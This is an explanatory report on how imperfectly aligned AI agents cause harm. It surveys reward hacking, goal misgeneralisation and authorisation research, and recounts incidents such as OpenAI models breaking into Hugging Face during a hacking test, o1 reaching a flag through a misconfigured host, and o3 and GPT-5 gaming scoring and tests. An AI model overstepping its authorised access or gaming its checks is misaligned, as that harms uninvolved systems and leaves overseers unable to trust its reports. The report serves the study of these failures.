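# How imperfectly aligned AI models cause real-world harm through ordinary tool use

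## What alignment, tools and authorisation mean here

Alignment is the match between what an AI model does and what its developers and users want. The match is never perfect. When a chatbot only writes text for a person to read, a small mismatch usually leads to a bad answer. But many models now also run programs, install software and send requests over the internet, so a small mismatch can lead to a deleted database or a break-in at a company unrelated to the task. This can happen even when nobody has asked for anything harmful and the model has no plan to harm people. The subject became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models, while taking a test of hacking skill, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the test's solutions.

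### Objective, reward, goal and belief

The models in this report are large language models, which are neural networks that learn to continue text from a very large body of writing. Developers then train them further, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores each attempt, and the training adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

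Suppose a company trains such a model to repair software. The intended objective is a working program, repaired without damaging anything else on the machine. Much of this objective goes unstated, because nobody thinks to tell a programmer to leave the customer records alone. A computer cannot score the objective directly, so the company uses a measurable stand-in, or proxy, and gives the model a point when the program's tests pass. These points are the training reward. The model's learned goal is what it tends to pursue after training, which might be working software, passing tests, or something vaguer, such as reaching the end of a task by any available route. The model also has beliefs about its situation, for example that the database it is using is a practice copy. If that belief is false and the database is live, the model can delete the customer records even if its goal is exactly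 right.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) named two of these gaps by distinguishing "outer alignment", the fit between the programmers' intention and the training objective, from "inner alignment", the fit between the training objective and the objective that the trained model follows. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) traces outer failures largely to objectives that leave something out, and inner failures to training on a limited range of data. In reward hacking, a model exploits the outer gap to get a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. In goal misgeneralisation, an inner failure, a model keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues something other than what its developers intended.

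*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines a model's behaviour as consistent with a goal in a given setting if we can view the behaviour there as performing some task well. The model doesn't need to represent the goal internally or "desire" it. Several goals can therefore fit the same behaviour. For example, as long as repairing the software and passing the tests coincide, we can't tell from the scores which of the two the model has learned.

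OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave, and its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the models do not yet fully behave that way. Training can accidentally teach a model something that contradicts the Model Spec, and it cannot cover every case that arises in real use. A model can also produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave wrongly in situations unlike those it trained on.

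Beliefs need separate treatment because a false belief can do the same damage as a bad goal. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), from Claude developer Anthropic, states that the line between an aligned action and a harmful one depends on the model's understanding of its situation. To reduce this dependence, the *Model Spec* asks a model to act as if its side effects will be real, even when it is probably inside a simulation or a test, unless someone has explicitly instructed it otherwise. The exception matters because the person giving the instruction may be wrong about the environment.

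Developers do not agree on whether harm from a false belief counts as misalignment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, reserves the word for harm that a system knowingly causes against its developer's intent. If the system did not know that its outputs would lead to the harm, the paper calls it a mistake. It reads "knowingly" broadly, to include a bias that works like an instinct and a model that training has led to believe some harmful action is good. The *Model Spec* includes simple misunderstandings under "misaligned goals", such as an assistant deleting every file when the user asks it to clean up the desktop. Readers therefore need to know which definition a speaker is using to interpret a claim that an incident was or was not an "alignment failure".

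### How a model acts on the world

A language model by itself can only write. To act, it needs other software to carry out what it writes, and the combination is an agent. After collecting 211 competing definitions of the term, the programmer Willison (2025) settled on one in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*: an agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal.

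The harness, the software around the model, supplies the instructions and a list of tools, with notes on how to call each one. The model writes a message to a tool, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The harness runs the command and adds the result to the conversation. The model reads the updated conversation and writes its next message. This loop repeats until the model ends its turn or the harness stops it. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. This chain of thought gives investigators some evidence of what a model was trying to do, but not proof.

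Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that an agent's mistakes can spread and compound, because every action changes the environment for the next one. It also distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. An agent may write in the transcript that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

How much an agent can change depends on its tools:

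- A command line lets it do nearly anything that its computer account may do, including reading, overwriting and deleting files, starting programs and connecting to other machines.
- A package installer fetches ready-made software from a registry, such as PyPI, the public registry for the Python language. It sounds tamer than a command line, but installing a package can mean running code that strangers wrote, and the machine needs some path to a server elsewhere. Registries also take uploads. An agent that can publish a package can affect computers whose owners have never heard of it.
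- A web request can fetch a page (a GET request) or submit data (usually a POST request), which may place an order or alter a record. Fetching is not always harmless either, since the address can itself carry information. In one of the *Model Spec*'s examples, a web page invites the assistant to put a user's social security number into a link.

### Access and authorisation

In a hypothetical case, an office worker asks an agent to finish a quarterly report by the evening. The report needs sales figures from a system that the agent's account cannot open. The agent finds a text file in a shared folder where a colleague has saved her password. It logs in as her, copies the figures and delivers an accurate report on time.

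The password is a credential, meaning any password, key or token that gives access to a computer system. Reading it gave the agent access to the sales system, in that it was technically able to log in. But the agent did not have authorisation, because neither the colleague nor anyone else entitled to decide had allowed it to use her account. The login was outside the scope of the task, which is the set of systems and actions the task permits, whether or not anyone stated them.

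Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* that overstepping is a failure whatever the outcome, because the user loses control over what happens in their name and may have to answer for it. They also explain that agents have trouble recognising the limits of their authority because much of their permission comes in ordinary sentences, which are ambiguous and depend on context, whereas traditional software enforces permissions that an administrator has set out exactly. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, adds that agents choose their own path, so the permissions a task requires depend on the plan the agent picks. The survey also holds that contextual information can inform a decision without itself granting authority, a distinction that applies to the password file.

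Zhang and colleagues measured how often agents overstep their authorisation when a permitted route is also open to them. They built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases and ran four models in three harnesses. The agents acted outside their authorisation in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. Reasoning effort made almost no difference (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high). The harness mattered for some models. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, overstepped in 13.5% of its runs in OpenAI's own harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest, although consulting the user may not have caused the difference.

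Greater ability does not seem to solve the problem. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models tasks designed to have a sufficient permitted route and a tempting forbidden shortcut. The models that completed more tasks generally also crossed more boundaries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92% of its runs and crossed a boundary in 57%. Llama 4 Maverick crossed one in only 3%, but it completed just 27%, and a model that gets little done has few chances to cross a boundary. For 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one run succeeded without crossing a boundary, so the agents generally did not have to cross one to succeed. Some tasks may have required it, since a human check of 20 tasks found the permitted route workable in 70%. Both studies deliberately tempted the agents, and Cao and colleagues warn against reading their rates as estimates for everyday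 use.

### From a gap to harm

With a small change, the office case would harm outsiders. Suppose the colleague's password also opens a supplier's ordering system, and the agent, still short of one figure, logs in there and downloads a file that includes other customers' prices. The missing figure is an obstacle, and the agent responds to it by acting beyond its scope. The supplier's system permits the action because the password is valid. The action affects firms that had no part in the report and no say in how the agent was set up.

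Flawed goals and false beliefs can both lead an agent to use the password, and the supplier loses the same data in either case. An agent whose learned goal is to finish the task, with little weight given to unstated limits, may use the password even though it knows whose it is. An agent with better goals may use it because it wrongly concludes that the colleague left it there for that purpose, or that the supplier's site is a mock-up.

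*SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 200 papers on agent security, divides an agent's action into forming a belief, forming an intention and receiving permission. The weakness it identifies is that permissions stay fixed while the agent's trustworthiness varies as it runs. For example, a login page checks the agent's password but not the reasoning that led the agent to log in.

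The harm occurs only if every step happens. It would have been avoided if the worker had attached the figures, the supplier had demanded a second proof of identity, or the agent had stopped and asked. The *Model Spec* requires the agent to stop and ask when it cannot complete a task within its agreed scope, even if it thinks the user would be better off if it went further.

In the cases covered here, nobody gives the model a harmful instruction. This separates them from misuse, in which a person deliberately directs a model to cause harm, and from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read. The *Model Spec* gives the example of an article on productivity whose last line tells the assistant to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward them to a stranger. Under its rules, web pages, quoted text and tool outputs carry no authority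 of their own. Prompt injection is a serious problem, but defending against it would not stop all overstepping. Zhang and colleagues compared 87 pairs of tasks that differed in the source of pressure. Agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs with a malicious injection and in 23.5% with ordinary pressure, where there was no hostile text for a filter to catch.

### Why developers test hacking with fewer safeguards

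Developers use evaluations to find out what a model can do or tends to do. They usually run the risky ones in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. A sandbox often has a deliberate opening because many tasks require extra software. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) describes a now common arrangement in which the agent can reach only an approved list of package sites, through a controlled intermediary. Containment then depends on the intermediary and the people who configure it.

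The capture-the-flag exercise is a standard test of hacking skill. The developer gives the model a fictional scenario in which a secret piece of data, the flag, is on another machine in the network. The model has to break in and retrieve it, and the exercise prescribes no method. Breaking in is authorised only if the target belongs to the exercise; otherwise it is an intrusion. The model has to judge whether a machine belongs to the exercise from its instructions and from what it finds on the network.

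Publicly available models have several layers of protection. Training teaches them to refuse dangerous requests, and separate programs called classifiers watch for such requests and block some that training doesn't stop. These layers interfere with tests of ability, because a refused or blocked request doesn't show whether the attempt would have worked. Google DeepMind's plan uses tests without protections to check whether a dangerous capability exists, and calls for protections if it does. OpenAI leaves out its production classifiers to estimate the most its models can do. Anthropic also runs hacking evaluations without the classifiers and monitoring it normally uses against misuse, and some of its tests use "helpful-only" models, which also lack the usual safety training. Without those layers, safety depends more on the sandbox, and Anthropic says the practice is safe only if the evaluation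 is appropriately contained.

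## 1960 to 2022: why an almost right objective can produce bad actions

Long before language models existed, people worried about machines that would competently carry out the wrong purpose. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener started from the checkers programs of his day, which reviewed their past games and changed the weight they gave to features such as pieces gained or lost. After 10 to 20 hours of play, they could beat the people who had programmed them. Wiener concluded that a machine can go beyond some of its designers' limitations, and that the designers may not understand what it did until long after it has finished.

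One of his examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Another is a machine that decides when to launch weapons. It would have to learn from war games, because getting enough experience from real "push-button" wars would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points but sacrifice the country's survival. In both cases, the machine does exactly what its instructions reward, which is only a proxy for what people want.

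Wiener attributed much of the danger to speed. An off switch only helps if its owner knows when to use it, and a fast machine may finish before anyone knows to stop it. He argued that if a machine acts too fast and irrevocably for people to interrupt it, they need to be certain beforehand that its purpose is the one they want and not just "a colorful imitation of it".

### Why most goals favour gaining resources and access

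The owner of Wiener's factory is the victim of his own machine. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that a machine might also harm strangers, because other people's resources are useful for almost any goal. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007; published in conference proceedings in 2008), he predicted that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

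In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, Omohundro gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot chooses the actions most likely to achieve that goal. It can't play chess while it is off, so any plan that ends with someone switching it off scores badly. Plans that acquire more energy, matter and time score well because these would help it play. Its goal includes nothing about the people who own these resources, so unless its designers were very careful, Omohundro expected such a robot to resist shutdown, break into other machines and steal resources. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) repeats the general point that most goals require physical and computational resources, and that having more of them usually allows a better outcome.

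The same calculation applies to the office agent that found a colleague's password. Suppose the agent has a 60% chance of finishing its report with its own access and a 90% chance with the password. If its objective gives 1 point for a finished report and nothing for anything else, the expected scores are 0.6 and 0.9, so using the password scores higher whatever the report is about. It scores lower only if the objective subtracts more than 0.3 points for using the password, and no designer can list in advance every account and machine that should carry such a penalty.

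*What power seeking theorems do not show*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, challenges the use of "instrumental convergence", the idea that power helps with many different goals, to argue that AI systems will seek power and be difficult to align. That argument has a gap, because a useful resource may not be worth the effort of taking it or the risk that people will notice and intervene. Omohundro was also describing something close to an ideal planner, which he expected AI systems to become by improving themselves. But an agent can cause harm through ordinary tool use without being an ideal planner or pursuing power in general. It only has to lack something its task requires, find a way to get it, and have an objective that gives little weight to who it belongs to.

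Omohundro also pointed out that if the chess robot's objective is to maximize an internal counter of won games, the robot can increase the counter without playing. He thought designers could avoid this by writing the objective in terms of what they want to happen in the world. Later work showed why such objectives are difficult to write.

### Side effects and reward hacking

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) discusses accidents in practical machine learning rather than superintelligence, using a cleaning robot as its running example.

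A side effect is damage to something that the objective leaves out. Suppose a robot is rewarded only for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way. The robot will probably knock over the vase. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but the robot might also damage a wall or short out an electrical socket, and it may not be feasible to list every kind of damage. An objective that covers only one part of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest, so the agent may cause major disruption for a tiny advantage. Amodei and colleagues suggest that the objective should be closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment".

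Nobody has a simple formula for those constraints. A penalty for any change to the environment would lead the robot to resist changes that people make. The designer could instead compare the robot's effects with what would have happened if it had done nothing, but a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box is dangerous. Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising influence, so that the robot would not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it had no plan to use the water there. A similar rule would be useful for passwords, so that an agent would not hold ones it had no plan to use. But the best-known measure of influence, called empowerment, counts how many distinct outcomes an agent can select, regardless of their importance. A button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as a single bit, because the agent can only press it or not.

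In reward hacking, the problem is with the score itself. If the cleaning robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes. This is the difficulty with Omohundro's remedy. The designer wants a clean office, but the robot can only check the office through imperfect sensors, so the reward often depends on what the sensors report. An agent with enough ways to act could also, in principle, tamper with the computation of its reward. Or the designer may choose a measure that normally tracks success but stops doing so once an agent optimises it. For example, a cleaning robot normally uses more bleach when it cleans more, but a robot rewarded for using bleach may pour it down the drain. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975.

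The boat-race agent soon became a standard example. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play the video game CoastRunners. Most people would say the goal is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's researchers assumed that these points would reflect progress. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets repeatedly as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20% more than human players. The crashes are also side effects, because damage to the other boats did not outweigh the points.

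DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, attributed the failure to reward shaping. Developers often reward steps toward a goal, because an agent rewarded only at the end may learn very slowly. These intermediate rewards can change which behaviour scores best overall, and in this case they made circling score higher than finishing.

### How much an omission can cost

The vase and the boat race don't show how much value an incomplete objective can destroy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied this in a mathematical model. A person cares about several attributes of the world, and a robot acts on an objective that includes only some of them. The main assumptions are:

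- The person always prefers more of each attribute, but limited resources force trade-offs between them.
- The robot's objective increases with every attribute it includes and ignores the others.
- The robot keeps improving its score towards the highest level possible, and nobody stops it or changes its objective.

In a simple example with two attributes, an agent has 10 units of effort. It spends x units on its task and the remaining y on care for other people's systems. The true value of the result is ln x + ln y, but the proxy is ln x alone. The natural logarithm, ln, rises more and more slowly as a number grows and falls without limit as the number approaches zero.

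| Effort on task (x) | Care for others' systems (y) | Proxy (ln x) | True value (ln x + ln y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.00 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 2.30 | −2.30 |

Up to an equal split, the proxy and the true value rise together, and a developer who saw only this range would have good reason to trust the proxy. Moving from (5, 5) to (9, 1) raises the proxy by 0.59 but lowers the true value by 1.02. The last step raises the proxy by 0.10 and lowers the true value by 4.50. At x = 9, a small shift of effort reduces care's contribution to the true value by nine times as much as it raises the proxy, and at x = 9.99 by about a thousand times as much. The proxy cannot rise above ln 10, about 2.303, but the true value has no lower limit.

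Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this pattern holds generally under their assumptions. If the process settles in a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible level, because as long as a missing attribute is above its minimum, the robot can reduce it a little and use the freed resources to improve its score. A second theorem gives conditions under which the value of the final state falls below any chosen level. First, for every level of value, the possible states of the world at or above that level must form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one missing attribute must be able to fall far enough. The two-way split meets both conditions if we take ln x and ln y as the attributes.

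The paper also applies the model to a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they include only the first two in the objective because these are easier to measure. As the system optimizes this objective, overall value rises at first, then levels off and falls. In the model, the same eventually happens whichever two attributes the designers choose. The meta-review from NeurIPS (2020), the machine-learning conference where the paper appeared, was mostly positive but raised doubts about how well the results apply to current real-world settings. The model is best read as a demonstration that optimizing a proxy further can reverse its benefits, and it cannot be used to predict when this would happen for a real agent.

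### When the conclusion fails

The conclusion fails if the harm has a limit. Suppose the owners of the other systems have backups and permission checks that guarantee the equivalent of one unit of care, whatever the agent does. The agent then stops at (9, 1), where the true value is 2.20, which is worse than the best possible result of 3.22 but not disastrous.

Stopping the agent early also works. If it starts at (1, 9) and someone stops it before x reaches 9, the true value will be higher than at the start. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) proved a related result about capability. Under certain conditions, highly capable agents that pursue a fixed objective based only on outcomes cause catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount produces valuable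 results. In their example of a coding agent that manages software for an energy grid, an agent that acted at random would be unlikely to do much damage, because even getting a code change accepted takes considerable skill.

A third remedy is to stop the agent from reducing anything its objective omits. Suppose it begins with 3 units of effort on the task, 5 on care and 2 unused. If it must leave care at 5, it can still put the unused effort into the task, which raises the true value from 2.71 to 3.22. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a general version of this result. They also noted that the remedy is hard to apply, because the designer would have to protect a large and unknown set of things.

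People can also revise the objective as the agent works. In the worst case this fails, because the robot might destroy a great deal for a tiny gain before anyone responds, and the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. Revision works better if the robot never wastes resources, so that anything it takes from one attribute goes to the attributes in its objective. The person can then regularly update the objective to target the attributes that matter most at the time. For this to guarantee improvement, the robot must change the world slowly enough for the person to keep up, which is a mathematical version of Wiener's concern about speed. The robot must also not interfere with the person's ability to change its objective, though Omohundro's chess robot would have a reason to interfere.

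### A formal definition of reward hacking

The theorem about omissions describes what happens when an agent pushes a proxy to its limit. In practice training stops well before that, so developers also need to know whether smaller improvements are safe. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal definition that covers any improvement, large or small. It compares policies, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Let J₁(π) be the average total reward that policy π earns under the true reward, and J₂(π) the average total under the proxy. The two rewards are "hackable" if the available policies include some π and π′ for which

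J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Policy π scores higher than π′ on the proxy but lower on the true reward. The split of effort between task and care is hackable because (9, 1) scores higher than (5, 5) on the proxy.

The example of a cleaning robot shows how small differences matter. Suppose an owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, but asks the robot to clean only the attic and the bedroom. This request is a proxy for what the owner wants. Although it omits the kitchen, it never ranks a worse choice of rooms above a better one. If the owner mentions only the attic, the proxy wrongly ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Ignoring differences in importance can also be harmless or harmful. If the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, a proxy that counts each room as 1 is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy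 wrongly ranks cleaning the attic and the bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

Skalse and colleagues then proved that unhackable proxies are very rare if the agent may choose any policy, including policies that act partly at random. In that case, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, or if either the proxy or the true reward treats all policies as equal.

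Gambles between policies illustrate the main idea of the proof. Suppose the two rewards agree on the best and the worst policy. A third policy might be exactly as good under the true reward as a gamble that follows the best policy with probability 0.6 and the worst otherwise, but as good under the proxy as a gamble with probability 0.8. A gamble with probability 0.7 is then better than the third policy under the true reward and worse under the proxy, so the rewards are hackable. To avoid this, the two probabilities would have to match for every policy, and then the rewards would rank all policies identically.

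If the agent can choose from only a finite set of policies, useful simplified proxies do exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected the theorem by adding a condition, which is that the policies must differ from one another in more than one direction. (Technically, their "visit counts", which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, must not lie on one line.)

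Skalse and colleagues suggest that the definition may be too strict. It counts a pair of rewards as hackable even if training would never find the bad policy. It also counts disagreements that don't matter much, such as an excellent policy that earns a low proxy score. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a looser definition in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. They require the proxy to correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and they call the proxy hackable only if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. Developers want to know whether more training would leave the system worse than a sensible starting point, and this definition is closer to that question.

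### CoinRun: the right reward and the wrong goal

The reward in the boat race was wrong, but an agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It earns 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward matches the intended objective exactly.

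During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. "Get the coin" and "move right" had earned the same reward throughout training, and "move right" appears to have been easier to learn.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes touch it by accident, so a success rate alone can mislead. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023) found that an agent with the standard training got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. *CoinRun* suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better because it avoided monsters and lava.

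Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation as a failure in which an agent earns little reward in a new setting, but its behaviour there is easier to explain as the pursuit of some goal than as the output of a mechanism without one. To make the second condition precise, they require that the agent's actions be more probable, on average, if it were pursuing a reward drawn from a range of possible rewards than if it were following a rule drawn from a range of rules with no goal behind them. This condition distinguishes the failure in CoinRun from a loss of skill, in which the agent would stumble about or fall into the lava. Goal misgeneralisation may be more dangerous than a loss of skill because the agent can use its skills to reach bad outcomes that an incompetent agent would never reach.

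More varied training helps in this game. The agents did much better when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. Shah and colleagues found in their 2022 paper on goal misgeneralisation that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to reach coins placed anywhere. However, the researchers knew which two goals to separate, while a developer of a general-purpose agent would have to guess which features of training happen to go together, such as "this machine is reachable" and "this machine is part of the exercise".

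Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues suggests how hard such guesses can be. They trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward had not determined whether colour or shape mattered.

In another game, an agent earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which gained it nothing and delayed its reward. Omohundro expected agents to gather resources because they would work out that resources are useful. This agent gathered more keys than it could use, apparently because collecting them had led to reward in training. An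 agent can acquire more access than its task requires for either reason, but only the one Omohundro described depends on sophisticated planning.

### Sudden changes as agents improve

A flawed reward may cause no trouble until an agent becomes skilled enough to exploit it. In 2022, Alexander Pan and colleagues studied this by hand-writing flawed rewards for several simulated environments. Skalse and colleagues report that optimising these rewards led to reward hacking in 5 of 9 settings. Pan's team and an earlier group led by Borja Ibarz both published cases in which the flawed "proxy" reward and the true reward rose together at first, then the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. Langosco and colleagues cite both studies as reasons to worry that agents pursuing imperfect proxies may fail suddenly as they become more capable.

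Gradual improvement can cause such a jump. Suppose that finishing the boat race earns 1,000 points, and that circling in the lagoon earns 1,200 if the agent times every turn perfectly. An agent that collects only 80% of the lagoon's points gets 960, so it scores higher by finishing the race. At 85% it gets 1,020, so circling scores higher. A slight improvement in steering has raised the agent's score by 2%, but the agent no longer finishes races. A test of the weaker agent's behaviour would have missed the flaw, which was already in the reward.

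This also makes it harder to rely on past success. Skalse and colleagues worry that, early in training, an agent may learn simple behaviours that earn a high true reward but a low proxy reward. This could lead developers to trust the proxy, and the true reward may then fall as further training raises the proxy reward. They recommend treating a learned reward as a way to train a policy in a safe and controlled setting, and checking that policy before using it elsewhere. The check is reliable only if the test is realistic and the setting is actually controlled.

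### Why the failures stayed in games and simulations

Up to 2022, most published examples of reward hacking were harmless, as Marklund and colleagues note, and developers could usually fix them by changing the objective. The agents had very few ways to act. The boat agent could steer a simulated boat and the CoinRun agent could move around a level, so no ordinary sequence of moves would have let either reach a stranger's computer. Each had also learned a narrow skill that was of little use elsewhere.

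People had time to intervene, too. A researcher who saw the boat circling could stop the program and write a new reward, losing only some computing time. According to Amodei and colleagues, developers of an advertising system could find an obvious fault in testing, or replace the system after a temporary loss of revenue. Many systems only made recommendations, and a person decided whether to act on them. Amodei and colleagues expected the danger to grow as agents became more autonomous, worked in more complex environments and acted over longer periods.

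Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell argue that recommendation systems had already caused significant harm by optimising clicks and similar measures, which contributed to misinformation, addiction and polarisation. These systems affected many people by ranking content, but they could not log in to other companies' computers. A small hardware experiment, described by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell in 2002, came closer to crossing that kind of boundary. They tried to evolve an electronic circuit that would produce a regular signal, and the winning circuit worked as a radio that picked up the signal from nearby computers. It did no damage, but it solved its task with something outside the intended system. Language models could use far more outside resources once developers gave them command lines and network connections.

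## 2023 to spring 2026: models get tools and overstep on real systems

Researchers had experimented with giving language models tools for a few years before the practice became widespread in 2023. There were still few real accidents to study, so Yangjun Ruan and colleagues simulated them. In their test, ToolEmu (2023), a language model simulates the tools. If the agent being tested tries to send a payment, the other model writes the reply that a banking program would plausibly give. This lets researchers see how a dangerous situation develops without building the program or risking anyone's money.

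ToolEmu has 144 cases covering 36 sets of tools. The user typically asks for something ordinary but leaves out a detail that a careful assistant would check before acting. Another model reads the transcript and judges whether the agent did something risky. It judged that even the safest agent failed in 23.9% of cases. This rate is rough, because human reviewers confirmed 68.8% of the failures as ones that could happen with real tools. It also applies to agents built on GPT-4 and its contemporaries, which newer models have since replaced.

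### An unplanned route to the flag

A year later, a similar failure happened by accident on a real computer network. OpenAI described it in the system card for its model o1 (2024). A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities and safety tests. OpenAI had given o1 a capture-the-flag exercise and a command line on a small test network. The machine that o1 was supposed to break into failed to start because of a bug. While looking for the cause, o1 found a management service that a configuration mistake had left accessible on the computer hosting the exercise. It used this service to get the flag.

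Nobody outside OpenAI was affected, because the host was part of the test. OpenAI called the behaviour benign and compared it to ordinary troubleshooting, but also saw elements of instrumental convergence, because the model had responded to an impossible goal by acquiring more access. Both descriptions can be true, since a system administrator may well restart a broken machine through the same service, and whether that is a repair or an intrusion depends on whether the administrator has permission.

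### Models that recognise their own cheating

In 2025, evaluators found that newer models often looked for such routes even when nothing was broken. METR is an organisation that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. Its report *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how models from several developers, given tasks in software development and AI research, exploited flaws in the scoring instead of solving the problem. Most of the examples come from OpenAI's o3.

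How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task. An early version cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, it eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that o3 may have cheated more on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring program there, though the tasks may also have been harder and the harness was different. METR probably missed some cases, because each of its two detection methods overlooked cheating that the other found.

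Unlike the boat-racing agent that circled in a lagoon, o3 could often recognise that it was cheating. After o3 had planned one of its cheats, METR asked it whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" 10 times out of 10. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its cheating was what the user wanted.

METR also tried telling o3 not to cheat. The task was to make a program run faster, and the researchers counted how often o3's first response included a plan to cheat. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reprints the results as percentages. With 20 runs per prompt, they come to:

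| Added to the task | Runs with a plan to cheat, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 19 |
| Please do not cheat | 16 |
| Please do not reward hack | 14 |
| The program will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 14 |

With so few runs, the differences in results between the prompts could be due to chance, but cheating still occurred in most runs where the prompt clearly prohibited it. The people METR paid to attempt the same tasks also had a financial reason to score well, yet METR knows of only one who cheated in a comparable way.

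METR's tests do not train the model, so o3 gained no reward by cheating on them, and METR takes the cheating as evidence of what o3 had learned in training. In the terms used here, it suggests a learned goal closer to "get a high score" than to "do what the user wants". Alternatively, METR says the model may treat such tasks as games in which unusual solutions are part of the challenge. The Alzheimer's prompt doesn't rule this out, because the model could probably tell that the story was contrived. METR considered the cheating it had seen "relatively benign (if annoying)", since o3 described its tricks openly and the resulting programs usually failed in obvious ways.

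### Tasks that can only be passed by cheating

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures cheating with programming tasks that models cannot pass honestly. The researchers took tasks from two established benchmarks and altered the tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while one of the tests requires it to reject 7. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. Any run that passed had therefore broken the rules, so the researchers did not have to tell clever solutions from cheats, which is often hard.

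Each task had two altered versions, one with a changed expected answer and one with an added test that contradicted an existing test. On 349 realistic tasks involving many files, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated in 76% of the tasks with a changed answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On the contradictory version, o3 cheated in 49% and Claude Opus 4.1 in 50%. The models cheated much less on short, self-contained problems, and GPT-5 did so in only 2.9% of those with a changed answer. More capable models generally cheated more, but within the Claude family the newer Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7.

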